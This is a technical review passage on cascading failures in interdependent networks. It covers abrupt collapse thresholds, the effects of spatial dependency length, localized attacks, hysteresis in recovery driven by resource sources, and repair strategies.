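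For regular and power-law networks, the bound of 0.1756 holds only if the average degree is large. Yuan and colleagues found that sparse regular networks need more, about 20% if every node has five links and 28% if every node has two. Power-law networks with large hubs need less, and one with an exponent of 2.7 needed 8.6%.

The decline can still be steep without the jump. When 20% of the nodes are reinforced in two fully dependent random networks of average degree 4, the working share falls from 25% to 6% as the losses in each network rise from 29% to 34%. An operator might find this hard to distinguish from a sudden collapse, although some districts would stay in service.

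Reinforcement can also apply to dependencies. *Percolation Transitions in Edge-Coupled Interdependent Networks with Reinforced Inter-Layer Links* describes networks in which links, not nodes, depend on each other. Strengthening enough of these dependencies and the links they connect also prevents a sudden collapse.

### Connectivity links between the networks

Two networks can support each other as well as depend on each other. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (Hu, Ksherim and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of European airports and railways. Passengers reach airports by train, so each system suffers if the other stops, but travellers can also take a train when an airport closes. In the paper's model, some nodes have dependency links to the other network and some have connectivity links. A group of nodes cut off from its own network's giant component keeps working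 if a connectivity link joins it to the other network's giant component.

If every node depends on a partner, these cross-links have exactly the same effect as extra links within each network. Adding an average of one cross-link per node to two networks of average degree 4 is equivalent to raising their average degree to 5. The pair then collapses at 51% random loss instead of 38.6%. The collapse is still abrupt, with a jump of 25% of the nodes instead of 31%.

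With partial dependence, cross-links can turn a continuous transition into an abrupt one. Suppose all nodes in B depend on A, 35% of the nodes in A depend on B, and both networks have an average degree of 3. With 0.1 cross-links per node, Hu and colleagues found that both giant components drop sharply when 34% of A's nodes have failed, then shrink smoothly. Their formula for the smooth threshold implies that the components disappear when 49% of A's nodes have failed. With two cross-links per node, their equations imply that both components stay large until about 59% of A's nodes have failed, then vanish abruptly.

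Cross-links do not help a small component here. Nodes in B work only if their partners in A do, so when little of A is left, a link into B almost never reaches a working node. The smooth threshold therefore stays at 49%, however many cross-links there are. Cross-links do help a large component, and with enough of them it survives past the point where a small one could exist. The abrupt collapse results from this greater robustness, and removing cross-links to make the decline smoother would only make the network fail earlier.

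*Percolation on interacting networks with feedback-dependency links* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2013) found that when the networks had few cross-links, adding more narrowed the range of dependence that leads to an abrupt collapse, but when they had many, adding more widened it.

### What an engineer would have to measure

Predicting how two interdependent networks would collapse requires a map of each network and a list of which nodes depend on which in the other. The list should cover both directions, because one network may depend on the other far more than the reverse. It should also include how long each node can run without the node it depends on. A server with four hours of battery power keeps running through a short outage but fails in a longer one, so the same system can collapse gradually in a short outage and abruptly in a long one.

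If the list identifies nodes consistently across both maps, it also shows which links are shared and whether hubs depend on hubs. Finding out which districts can run in isolation is a separate task. An on-site generator is not enough, because whatever it depends on, such as a control signal, must also keep working.

With these data, an engineer can simulate the cascade on the actual networks instead of relying on formulas for random ones. Each run should remove nodes one at a time in random order and record the largest single drop in the share of nodes still working, because averaging the curves from many runs would hide a jump.

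The dependency data are the hardest to obtain. Yuan and colleagues tested their method on the western US power grid. They lacked data on the network it interacts with, so they coupled the grid to artificial networks and assumed that 65% of the nodes were dependent. The result is sensitive to that share. For two random networks with the grid's average degree of 2.7, the collapse is continuous up to a dependent share of 43%. At 45%, the collapse includes a jump of about 3% of the nodes, and at 50% the jump is 10%.

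## How distance shapes a collapse and its course in time

Most infrastructure links places that are near each other. A power line usually runs to the next substation, whereas any node in a random network can link to any other. To study the effect of distance, physicists often replace random networks with a square lattice, a grid in which each node links to its four nearest neighbours.

A single lattice loses its giant component when random failures have removed about 41% of its nodes, so the threshold p_c for the fraction p of nodes that remain is 0.593. The transition is continuous but much steeper than in a random network. Just above the threshold, the size of the giant component is proportional to (p − p_c)^β, where β is 1 for a random network and 5/36 for a two-dimensional lattice. Halving the giant component therefore requires reducing p − p_c by a factor of 2 in a random network and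 147 in a lattice. When p is 0.1 percentage points above the threshold, the giant component of a lattice still contains about a third of all nodes.

### Two results that seem to contradict each other

Bashan and colleagues, in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, coupled two lattices in which a share of the nodes depended on nodes anywhere in the other lattice. The collapse is abrupt for any share above zero, whereas for two random networks in which every node has four links, it is abrupt only if the share exceeds 43%.

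The reason is the steepness of the single-lattice transition. Let G(x) be the giant component of one lattice, as a share of all its nodes, when a random fraction x remains. A node remains if it survived the initial failures and either needs no partner or has a partner in the other giant component. Hence

x = p(1 − q) + pqG(x).

G is zero up to x = 0.593, so the right-hand side is flat until that point and then rises vertically. The working solution cannot move down smoothly to x = 0.593, as a continuous transition would require, because a curve that rises vertically there touches the diagonal only further up, where the giant component is still large. If 10% of the nodes are dependent, about 42% of the network still works just before the collapse. The same formula gives a jump of about 20% when only one node in a thousand is dependent.

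Bashan and colleagues also coupled maps of the western US and European power grids to artificial random networks. With 20% or 40% of the nodes dependent, both grids collapsed abruptly, while two random networks with the same shares of dependent nodes declined smoothly. However, the European map had only about 1,250 nodes, and the researchers invented the partner network and the dependencies in both cases.

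Son, Grassberger and Paczuski reached a different conclusion in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011). They started with two copies of a lattice, deleted links at random from each, and made every node depend on the node at the same position in the other copy. Although every node was dependent, the transition was continuous. It was also less sharp than in a single lattice, with β = 0.172 instead of 0.139 in two dimensions and 0.51 instead of 0.42 in three. In the same simulations, coupled random networks did have a discontinuous transition.

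Their two-dimensional lattices had at most about 260,000 nodes, but larger simulations gave the same result. *Percolation transitions in the survival of interdependent agents on multiplex networks* (Grassberger, 2015) reports a continuous transition with β = 0.163, using lattices with up to a billion nodes. *Critical behaviors of cascading dynamics on multiplex two-dimensional lattices* (Choi, Min and Goh, 2023) reports the same value. Coupling does weaken the lattices. A single lattice holds together until it has lost half of its links, while a coupled pair holds together only until each lattice has lost 42%.

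### Where the partners are

The two results describe different systems. Bashan and colleagues placed partners at random positions, while Son and colleagues placed them at the same position. Bashan and colleagues cite the earlier result and accept that the transition is continuous when partners share a position.

If partners share a position, failures return to the neighbourhood they came from, where the lattice is already damaged. If partners lie at random positions, the loss of one district in A causes failures scattered across the whole of B, including places that the initial failures had spared.

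Sharabi and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by changing only the placement of partners. Their nodes lie along a line, and the chance of a link between two nodes at distance d falls as 1/d^(1+σ), so a small σ means many long links. With random partners, the pair of networks collapsed abruptly for every σ they tried. When partners were at the same position, the collapse was abrupt for σ up to 0.35 and continuous from 0.4 upwards. At σ = 0.5, the jump with random partners was 65% of the nodes, while the largest jump with partners at the same position fell from 31% in a network of about a thousand nodes to 2% in one of about a million.

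Placement therefore explains the disagreement about lattices, but the length of the connectivity links also matters. In *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023) conclude that the transition is continuous if connectivity and dependency links are both short, but abrupt if either kind is long enough.

Shared links alone do not explain the continuous transition. At the threshold, 58% of the links in one two-dimensional lattice also exist in the other. In three dimensions, only 36% do. Random networks with that much overlap would jump, but Grassberger still found a continuous transition. He found a jump only in five dimensions, where lattices behave much like random networks.

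Which case is more realistic depends on the infrastructure. Grassberger argues that dependency links should be the shorter kind in most real networks, because more depends on each of them. A server's electricity comes from nearby, but a substation may receive control signals from a centre hundreds of kilometres away.

### Why intermediate distances are the most dangerous

Between these two extremes, each node depends on a partner within some maximum distance r, measured in lattice spacings. Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, studied two lattices coupled in this way. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*, used a single lattice whose nodes depend on one another, with up to 25 million nodes. Both teams found that the collapse becomes abrupt at about r =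 8. Xue and colleagues describe these regimes:

| Dependency length r | Transition | Course of the collapse at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Continuous | Damage grows in many places at once |
| From 8 to a small fraction of the lattice's width | Abrupt, with no steepening decline beforehand | One hole forms and spreads through the lattice |
| Close to the lattice's width | Mixed-order | Failures occur everywhere, then the whole lattice fails within a few steps |

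Physicists call the formation and growth of a single hole nucleation, a term they also use for the first bubbles in a boiling liquid.

The system is most vulnerable near r = 8. In simulations by Li and colleagues, two coupled lattices collapsed after a random loss of 41% of the nodes at r = 0, 26% at r = 8 and 32% when partners could lie anywhere.

To see why, consider the edge of a hole. Suppose that all of lattice A on one side of a straight line has failed. Nodes of B right at the line have lost half of their possible partners, so only a fraction p/2 of them remains. Further from the line the fraction rises evenly, and it returns to p at distance r. Wherever it is below 0.593, lattice B cannot hold together. This weak strip has a width of

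r(2 × 0.593 − p)/p,

or about 14 spacings for r = 20 and p = 0.7. If the strip is wider than the typical fragments of a lattice that thin, the fragments break away. The edge then moves forward and weakens a new strip in A.

Longer dependency links widen the strip, so the edge can advance through denser lattices. Li and colleagues found that the highest density at which it advances rises linearly from 0.593 at r = 0 to 1 at about r = 38. Beyond that length, a straight edge moves through an otherwise undamaged lattice.

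However, a hole must form before its edge can advance. When r is below 8, random failures have already left many holes wider than r by the time their edges can advance. These holes start growing at the same time and can stop at any point, so the decline is continuous. In this range, the system becomes more vulnerable as r increases.

When r is above 8, random failures leave no holes about r wide, so the first hole opens only if an area of that width thins out by chance. This becomes less likely as r grows, because the surviving share varies less between large areas than between small ones, just as it does between networks, so longer links require heavier losses to open the first hole. Vulnerability therefore peaks where r matches the size of the holes that random failures leave.

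Grassberger confirmed the change near r = 8 but disputes the decline in vulnerability beyond it. In simulations with r = 12 and up to 67 million nodes, the apparent threshold kept rising with the size of the lattice. Li and colleagues had noticed the same tendency. One hole is enough to destroy the system, and a larger lattice has more places where it can form. In an unlimited lattice, vulnerability might continue to increase with r, and Grassberger doubts that the transition would remain a true jump. The results of Xue and colleagues do not settle the matter, because their lattices were smaller than Grassberger's largest.

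The peak still matters for real infrastructure, which is finite, but its position depends on the system's size. The 4,941 nodes of the western US grid would form a lattice only about 70 nodes wide. A dependency length of 8 is more than a tenth of that width, which leaves little room for the middle regime.

### A long plateau, then a spreading hole

At the threshold, an abrupt collapse in a spatial network has two stages. Xue and colleagues followed one in a lattice of 25 million nodes with r = 50. For about 15 steps, each a connectivity step followed by a dependency step, the giant component hardly changed. Roughly 250 to 2,500 nodes failed in each step, most of them near the place where a hole later opened. The hole then grew until it covered the lattice. Grassberger stresses that these steps do not measure real time, and in real infrastructure their length would depend on factors such as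 how long batteries last.

The branching factor, the average number of new failures that each failure causes, describes the first stage. With unlimited dependency length, Xue and colleagues measured a branching factor of 1 at the threshold. It is below 1 when the initial damage is lighter, and the cascade dies out, but it eventually rises above 1 when the damage is heavier. Even at the threshold it does not stay at 1, because every failure weakens the network. Dilmoney and colleagues describe how it then grows until the system collapses.

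By a rough calculation, the plateau lasts for about N^(1/3) steps in a network of N nodes, so a network with a thousand times as many nodes has a plateau ten times as long. If each failure causes one other on average, a cascade that is still running after t steps typically has about t failures per step and t² in total. Losing t² of the N nodes raises the branching factor by about t²/N. Over another t steps, this raises the number of failures per step by a fraction of about t³/N, which becomes important when t³ is comparable to N.

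If r is limited, the same process takes place inside an area of about r² nodes. Replacing N with r² gives r^(2/3), the scaling that Xue and colleagues found. This plateau's length does not depend on the size of the lattice.

Other measurements support the exponent of 1/3. Sharabi and colleagues found values from 0.33 to 0.35 where the collapse was clearly abrupt. Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024) found 1/3 in coupled superconductors, in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*. At the theoretical threshold for random networks, where the expected exponent is 1/4, Grassberger measured 0.28 in networks of up to 67 million nodes. He had no explanation for the difference.

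When r is limited, the branching factor at the threshold is well below 1 and approaches 1 only as r grows. The cascade can continue even though a value below 1 suggests it should die out, because the branching factor is an average over the whole lattice. Most of the lattice is in good condition, while the failures are concentrated in one weakening area. Once that area has become a hole, its edge can advance even though failures elsewhere die out.

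In the second stage, the edge of the hole moves a distance proportional to r in each step, so it crosses a lattice of width L in a number of steps proportional to L/r. If r increases tenfold, the plateau becomes 4.6 times as long and the second stage a tenth as long. If L doubles, only the second stage becomes longer. When r is close to L, the hole covers nearly the whole lattice as soon as it forms, so there is almost no second stage.

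### Why the giant component gives little warning

In two coupled random networks, the mutual giant component shrinks faster and faster near the threshold, which provides some warning of the collapse. Xue and colleagues found the same acceleration in lattices when r was close to the width of the system. When r was much smaller, the giant component declined steadily until it abruptly collapsed.

The damage that determines whether a system collapses can be too small to noticeably change the size of the giant component. In a lattice of 25 million nodes, a circle with a radius of 50 spacings contains about 7,900 nodes, or 0.03% of the system. Even if all of them failed, the giant component would shrink by only about 0.03 percentage points. Its size also does not indicate the dependency length r. Xue and colleagues found that, above their thresholds, lattices with very different dependency lengths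 had giant components of almost the same size after the same losses. Two systems could therefore have similar giant components even if one was about to collapse and the other could lose many more nodes.

Local measurements are more informative. Xue and colleagues divided the lattice into 100 square cells and tracked the share of surviving nodes in each. At first the share fell in all the cells together. With r = 50, one cell then lost its surviving nodes rapidly, and the others followed one after another. The largest connected area of failed nodes gave a similar signal, staying close to zero during the plateau and growing once the hole had formed. Both signals come late, but repair crews may still have some time to act while the damage spreads.

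### How a local attack can destroy a large system

An earthquake or a bomb destroys neighbouring nodes, so it can open a hole in the network that random failures would almost never produce. Berezin, Bashan and colleagues (2015), in *Localized attacks on spatially embedded networks with dependencies*, found that such an attack can do much more damage than the random failure of the same number of nodes. Many systems can withstand the random loss of a sizeable share of their nodes but collapse if a local attack exceeds a critical size.

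In an earlier version of the work, *Spatially localized attacks on interdependent networks* (2013), Berezin and colleagues randomly thinned out two coupled lattices, removed a circle of nodes from one, and followed the cascade. They found three kinds of system, depending on r and the average degree. In a stable system, a hole of any finite size stays local. An unstable system collapses without an attack. A metastable system, which lies between these two, survives unless a hole exceeds a critical radius.

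The critical radius exists because nodes at the edge of a small hole lose fewer partners than those at the edge of a large one. A node at the edge of a very large hole loses about half of its possible partners, but only a quarter if the hole's radius is half the dependency length. If 80% of the nodes were working before the attack, 60% still work at the edge of the smaller hole, just above the 59.3% required for a lattice to stay connected. A larger hole leaves fewer, and its edge can start to move. In practice, the weak strip must also be wide enough for fragments to break off.

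The hole size needed to cause a collapse does not depend on the size of the whole system. A hole with a radius of 20 spacings contains about 1,250 nodes, which is 0.1% of a network of one million nodes and 0.001% of a network of 100 million. If it is large enough to destroy the first network, it can also destroy the second, although the collapse takes ten times as many steps. The critical radius is smallest for the shortest dependency lengths in the metastable range. If the dependency length r is zero, the damage stays where it is, and if r is unlimited, the damage spreads too thinly to form an edge.

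Berezin and colleagues expect power grids to be highly vulnerable to local attacks because grids have a low average degree of about 3. They extrapolate this from a model in which every node has a partner and no node has a backup, and they did not measure how far apart partners are in a real grid.

Such a collapse can also occur when all dependencies are local. In *Spreading of localized attacks in spatial multiplex networks* (2017), every node depends on the node at its own position, but the connectivity links are longer than in a lattice. After an attack of the critical size, failures first occur at random within a disc about as wide as these links are long. The damage then spreads outwards to the system's boundaries.

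## Why restoring takes more than was lost

The equation for the mutual giant component, P = p(1 − e^(−kP))², does not determine whether a collapsed pair of networks recovers at the threshold where it failed. It is consistent with two restart rules like those in the five-town example, and the pair recovers at that threshold under only one of them.

### Two restart rules for the same equation

If all intact nodes switch on together, the pair of networks recovers at the same threshold where it collapsed. Under the cascade-free definition that Son and colleagues use, whether two damaged networks contain a mutual giant component does not depend on the order of losses and repairs, so the component has only one size at each p. In *Towards real-world complexity*, Lee, Min and Goh (2015) conclude that this transition has a jump but no hysteresis.

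The nodes have to switch on together because membership depends on the whole network. Baxter, Cellai and colleagues (2016) point out in *A unified approach to percolation processes on multiplex networks* that one cannot tell whether a node belongs from its immediate neighbours.

Suppose that a repaired node starts only if it already has a working neighbour in each network. A very small working share then dies out, for the same reason that a very small mutual giant component cannot sustain itself. In a fully repaired pair with an average degree of 4, the working share grows only if it starts above about 9%, the unstable point where the curve crosses the diagonal.

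The collapsed state P = 0 is therefore stable at every p, including p = 1. Buldyrev and colleagues noted that this solution exists for any p but set it aside as trivial. Under the second rule, it means that after a total collapse, engineers can replace every failed part and nothing restarts. Lee and colleagues call the collapsed pair an absorbing state, which is the physics term for a state that a system can enter but not leave.

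Real infrastructure fits neither rule well. Operators cannot switch on a whole country at once, but some plants can start without outside help.

### Sources that supply two networks

*Multiple resource demands and viability in multiplex networks* (Min and Goh, 2014) adds such plants to the model. Each node stands for a place, such as a town, that needs two resources. Each resource travels through its own random network, or layer. A randomly chosen share ρ of the nodes are sources, which produce both resources and need no support. Any other node works only if, in each layer, a chain of working nodes connects it to a source.

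If both layers have average degree z, the working share V satisfies

V = ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − e^(−zV))².

The first term counts the sources, and the second counts the other nodes, which need at least one working neighbour in each layer. If there are no sources, the equation reduces to the one for an undamaged pair of dependent networks. A small group around a single source counts as working even if it is cut off from the rest of the network, so any jump in V is a real loss of service and not a result of counting small groups as failed.

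Min and Goh represent damage as a loss of links, which lowers the average degree z. In *Weak percolation on multiplex networks* (2013), Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues independently derived the same equation and included the random loss of nodes. If a fraction p of the nodes survives, the survivors behave like an undamaged system with average degree pz.

### Activation and deactivation

Min and Goh find the working nodes with two procedures. The cascade of deactivations, which describes a running system that suffers damage, starts with every node on and repeatedly switches off those that cannot reach a source in both layers. The cascade of activations, which describes a restart after a collapse, starts with only the sources on and repeatedly switches on nodes that have a working neighbour in each layer.

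Every node that the activations reach also survives the deactivations, but the reverse is not true. Consider a source S that supplies electricity and data to four towns:

- Power lines: S – A – B – C – D
- Data links: S – C – A – D – B

If all four towns are running, each has an unbroken chain to S in both layers, so all keep running. Once all four have shut down, none can restart, even with every line intact. Town A gets electricity from S, but its data neighbours, C and D, are off. Town C gets data from S, but its power neighbours, B and D, are off. B and D have no working neighbours in either layer.

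A temporary generator in C would break the deadlock. C would start and pass data to A. D would then get electricity from C and data from A, and B would then get electricity from A and data from D. C would then no longer need the generator, because B would pass electricity from A on to C. The towns support one another in a loop while they run, but restarting them one at a time from the source alone cannot create that loop.

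Large random networks behave in the same way. The right-hand side of the equation, plotted against V, can cross the diagonal three times. Activation starts from V = ρ and climbs to the lowest crossing, while deactivation starts from V = 1 and falls to the highest. With 4% sources and z = 2.5, these crossings are at 6% and 68%, with an unstable one at 26%. Min and Goh compare the system to a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The ridge between the valleys is at 26%, so outside help that briefly keeps more than 26% of the nodes running could carry the system to the 68% state.

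A network with only one layer has no second stable state. Each node needs just one working neighbour, so the curve bends downwards from the start and crosses the diagonal once. Min and Goh accordingly found no hysteresis in a single network. Two stable states arise in a two-layer network because nodes need support in both layers at once.

### The loop in numbers

The equation gives the following values for 4% sources:

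| Average degree z | Working share while links are being lost | Working share while links are being restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 96% | 96% |
| 3.0 | 86% | 86% |
| 2.8 | 81% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 68% | 6% |
| 2.3 | 5% | 5% |

As z falls, the system collapses at z = 2.35, where the working share drops from 47% to 5%. When z rises again, the system recovers only at z = 2.88, where the share jumps from 9% to 83%. Between these thresholds the system is bistable, and its history determines which state it is in.

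The same thresholds apply to lost nodes. A system with an original average degree of 4 collapses when 41% of its nodes have failed, since 0.59 × 4 is about 2.35. It recovers when repairs have reduced the losses to 28%.

Both thresholds are folds, points at which a stable state merges with an unstable one and disappears. *Threshold Networks* (2026) covers a broad class of models with folds and links them to abrupt shifts in ecosystems and to epidemics that persist under conditions in which they could not have started. In all these cases, reversing the change that pushed the system past a fold may not restore the earlier state.

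### Why scarce sources make recovery so hard

The share of sources has little effect on the collapse but a large effect on the recovery:

| Share of sources ρ | Collapse at z | Recovery at z | Approximation 1/(2√ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.45 | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| 1% | 2.43 | 5.30 | 5.0 |
| 2% | 2.41 | 3.87 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 2.35 | 2.88 | 2.5 |
| 8% | 2.23 | 2.25 | 1.8 |

The approximation in the last column follows from the behaviour of the equation when few nodes are working. If V and ρ are small, 1 − e^(−zV) is close to zV and 1 − ρ is close to 1, so

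V = ρ + z²V².

This is a quadratic equation in V, and its smaller solution is

V = (1 − √(1 − 4ρz²)) / (2z²).

The solution is the collapsed state that activation reaches. It exists as long as 4ρz² is at most 1. Beyond that point the low state disappears and the system climbs to the high one, so recovery comes at

z ≈ 1/(2√ρ).

Keeping the next term of the expansion adds one quarter to this value, which gives 5.25 for 1% sources, close to the exact 5.30.

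The square root appears because an ordinary node needs a working neighbour in each of the two layers, and the chance of this is about (zV)². When sources are rare, a node may have a working neighbour in one layer but seldom has one in both. Cutting the share of sources by a factor of 100 therefore raises the recovery threshold about tenfold. As the share approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit, which is consistent with a pair without sources staying collapsed permanently.

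At the recovery threshold, the quadratic gives V = 2ρ, so just before the system recovers, the sources have brought only about one ordinary node each into service. With 1% sources, the working share rises from 1% to 2.1% as z increases from zero to 5.3, and then jumps to 99%. Someone watching the working share during repairs would see almost no progress until the jump.

### Where the jump and the loop disappear

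As the share of sources grows, the two thresholds approach each other and meet at

ρ = (2 ln 2 − 1)/(2 ln 2 + 3) ≈ 0.088, z = ln 2 + 3/2 ≈ 2.19.

To find this point, Min and Goh looked for the values at which all three crossings merge into one. At those values, an ordinary node has exactly a 50% chance of a working neighbour in each layer. With more sources, the curve crosses the diagonal only once at every z, so the working share changes smoothly, and activation and deactivation end in the same state.

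The figure of 8.8% assumes that each source supplies both resources. Min and Goh also considered sources that produce only one, such as a power plant that still needs water from elsewhere. If each resource has its own random share ρ of sources, the equation becomes

V = [ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − e^(−zV))]².

Min and Goh give a critical share of 0.347 for this case, but solving their equation gives 0.1756 for each resource. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcing a share of 0.1756 of the nodes is enough to prevent a jump in two fully dependent random networks. The values match because a reinforced node also keeps its neighbours supplied in one network while depending on a partner in the other.

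More layers make recovery even harder. For n resources, the exponent in Min and Goh's original equation rises from 2 to n. The share of sources needed to remove the loop is then 16% for three layers and 25% for five. With three layers and 1% sources, the system collapses at z = 3.07 and doesn't recover until z reaches 12.6.

Min and Goh propose two ways to manage the risk, adding sources and making networks denser. If z is above 2.455, a running system keeps a high working share however few sources it has. But when sources are scarce, the low state also exists at these densities, so a dense network that has shut down completely may be unable to restart. Adding sources makes restarting easier by directly lowering the recovery threshold.

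Losing sources can produce a separate hysteresis loop. At z = 2.4, the equation predicts that the system collapses when the share of sources falls to 2.3% and recovers only when it rises to 6.5%. Operators would need almost three times as many sources to restart the system as to keep it running.

### Three meanings of "more than was lost"

Min and Goh warn that recovery can be "exceedingly costly". This can refer to the last loss before the collapse, to all losses since the system was intact, or to the gap between the two thresholds. Of these, only the gap always follows from the model when ρ is below 0.088.

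Suppose links fail slowly until one more failure takes z below 2.35. Replacing that link does not restart the system, because z has to reach 2.88, so recovery takes far more links than the one just lost. But if a single storm takes z from 4 to 2.3, the repair needed is about 0.6, roughly a third of the 1.7 lost.

Kivelä, Arenas and colleagues (2014) write in *Multilayer Networks* that recovery might take more links than the network had lost in total. Whether it does depends on where the system began. The next table assumes 4% sources and repairs that begin as soon as the system has collapsed.

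| Average degree before any damage | Lost by the time of collapse | Needed for recovery | Needed, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.65 | 0.53 | 32% |
| 3.0 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 81% |
| 2.6 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 214% |

In the last row, full repair returns the system to z = 2.6, below the recovery threshold. About 74% of nodes worked at that density before the damage, but only about 6% work after every link is restored. To recover, the system needs more links than it had before the damage, or temporary support from outside.

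A system of this kind cannot have started from its sources alone at z = 2.6, so either it once had more links or something else helped it to start. With 4% sources, this case, in which the system stays down even after full repair, arises only for original densities between 2.35 and 2.88. With 1% sources, the range is 2.43 to 5.30, which includes the average degree of 4 used in most of the examples so far.

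The claim that the threshold is higher is the weakest of the three and the easiest to test, because it does not depend on how dense the system was at the start.

### A loop without a jump

Choi and colleagues ran both cascades on pairs of square lattices with up to 800 sites on each side. They placed sources at every boundary site and removed links at random. The giant cluster of working sites disappeared under deactivation when fewer than 57.6% of the links remained, but it appeared under activation only when at least 67.4% were in place. Both transitions were continuous.

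The lattice result separates abrupt collapse from the need for extra repair more clearly than the random networks do. The mutual giant component of two random networks jumps at the same threshold during damage and repair, while the lattices have a different threshold for each and no jump. An operator of a lattice-like system would see the decline coming but might still have to restore more than was lost.

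The gap is smaller in the lattices than in random networks with few sources, partly because a shared link can carry both resources, so one working site is enough to start its neighbour. Choi and colleagues found that shared links formed most of the large clusters that newly joined the working part during activation. At the activation threshold, about 45% of pairs of neighbouring sites have a shared link, just short of the 50% at which shared links alone would span the lattice.

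Shared links have a similar effect in random networks. In Min and colleagues' activation equation, a node can activate through one shared link or two unshared ones. If nodes have more than one shared link on average, activation can spread from very few sources, as it would in a single network, and the threshold no longer grows without limit as sources become rare. Min and colleagues found loops with jumps in both directions, one direction or neither, depending on the number of shared links.

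Whether collapse is abrupt also depends on the rule for failure. Baxter and colleagues studied a version in which a node survives as long as it has a surviving neighbour in every layer, even if no chain leads to a source. Two linked nodes can then sustain each other with a resource that neither could obtain in a restart. In two random networks, the collapse under this rule was continuous for every share of sources, but activation still jumped during recovery when sources were scarce.

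### What the model leaves out

In Min and Goh's model, a source has unlimited capacity. With 1% sources and an average degree of 4, 96% of nodes work when the system is running, so each source supports about 95 other nodes. A real plant might support far fewer. With limited capacity, the high state would be smaller or might not exist, and the thresholds in the tables would be too optimistic. Min and Goh leave this case to later work.

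The model also leaves out load. A link can carry any amount of either resource, and a node that switches on takes nothing from its neighbours. Restarting a real power grid involves matching supply to demand at every step, which the equation does not represent. The equation does not include time either, so it cannot show whether a battery would last until support arrived.

Random placement of sources probably makes recovery look harder than it has to be. With 1% sources and an average degree of 4, an ordinary node has only about a 0.15% chance of being next to a source in both layers. Planners could place sources so that many more nodes have this double support, which would give activation more places to begin. In the lattices of Choi and colleagues, sources make up a shrinking share of the sites as the lattice grows, yet the recovery threshold settles at 67.4%. The growth of the threshold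 as 1/(2√ρ) is therefore a result for sources scattered at random in random networks without shared links.

The wiring is also random, whereas real networks grow over time. If each new town joined a running neighbour in both layers, the whole system could restart in the order its towns joined, provided that those first links still existed. Later changes to the routes could make this restart order unworkable without affecting normal service, and the problem would appear only after a complete shutdown.

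## Where and when to repair

The recovery thresholds give the number of nodes or links a collapsed system needs before it works again. They do not specify which nodes a crew should repair first, how it should divide its work between two networks, or whether it should start before the cascade has finished. Three models address these questions, and each defines repair differently.

### Repair during the cascade

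*Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) added repair to the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, in which every node in network A has a partner in network B. Random failures strike A and spread to B. Crews repair some of the failed pairs before the damage returns to A, and again after each later round.

Crews repair a pair only if its node in A has a link to A's giant component and its node in B has a link to B's. Di Muro and colleagues call these pairs the mutual boundary. Crews repair each one with probability γ, and both nodes return to service together.

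Under the model's rules, a repaired node without a link to the giant component fails again in the next round and makes its partner fail too. So only pairs with a working neighbour in each network are worth repairing. Min and Goh's model uses the same condition for switching on a node. Di Muro and colleagues add that, in practice, crews can bring equipment to a damaged site more easily if the system next to it still works.

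Suppose that every node has five links and 60% of the pairs fail. By the model's equations, the first round leaves a giant component of 33.7% of the nodes in A and 22.4% in B. Without repair, the system would collapse. After this round, 33.6% of all pairs lie on the mutual boundary. If γ is 0.5, crews repair half of them, which raises the working share to 50.5% in A and 39.2% in B. The next round of failures reduces these shares to 34.6% and 31.4%, both higher than after the first round. The repairs outpace the cascade, and the system recovers completely.

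For a given initial loss, the critical γ is the lowest repair probability that prevents collapse. The same relation gives the loss that the system can survive for each γ:

| Repair probability γ | Random loss that causes collapse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 63% |

This creates three phases. With losses below 53%, the system survives without repair. Between 53% and 63%, it survives if γ is high enough. Above 63%, even crews that repair the whole boundary in every round cannot save it, because they start only after the first round of failures, and by then B's core is too small to build on. After a loss of 65%, B has no giant component left, so there is no mutual boundary.

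The system either recovers fully or collapses totally. At γ = 0.5, it recovers after a loss of 60.8% and collapses after a loss of 60.9%. Crews continue as long as the mutual boundary contains any pairs, and in a large random network a partial core always has some on its boundary. The process can therefore end only when the core has disappeared or has regained everything it contained before the damage.

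This result depends on repair capacity growing with the damage. In the example, crews repair 17% of all pairs in one round, which is more than a quarter of the pairs that failed at the start. A utility with a fixed number of crews would repair a smaller share of a longer boundary, so its γ would be lowest when the boundary was longest.

Di Muro and colleagues tested the equations on simulated networks of a million nodes or more. The networks survived slightly larger losses than the equations predict, with thresholds for p up to 3% lower in regular networks and up to 8% lower in power-law networks. Nodes on the boundary tend to have more links than other failed nodes, and in the simulations, neighbours repaired together also regain the link between them.

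In this model, repair can work only if it starts before the cascade destroys the giant components. After that, there is no boundary to work from, and γ no longer matters. A cascade near the threshold first passes through a long plateau, and Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* that a small effort during the plateau could stop the collapse. When the system does recover, the number of repairs per round peaks early and then falls exponentially, so the last few nodes take up most of the recovery time.

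### Continuous failure and repair

In many systems, components constantly fail and recover. In a 2014 model by Antonio Majdandzic and colleagues, a node in a single network can fail by itself or because too few of its neighbours are active, and it recovers after a fixed period. Valdez and colleagues report that the share of active nodes in this model shows hysteresis, and that a finite network flips between a mostly active and a mostly inactive state.

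Majdandzic, Braunstein and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple tipping points and optimal repairing in interacting networks*, extended the model to two networks. A node can now fail in three ways:

- Internal failure: the node breaks down by itself and takes 100 time units to recover.
- External failure: if no more than m of its k neighbours are active, the node fails with probability r per unit of time.
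- Dependency failure: if its partner in the other network has failed, the node fails with probability r_d per unit of time.

External and dependency failures last only one time unit unless their cause persists. In the main example, k is 16, m is 8, r is 0.6 and r_d is 0.15.

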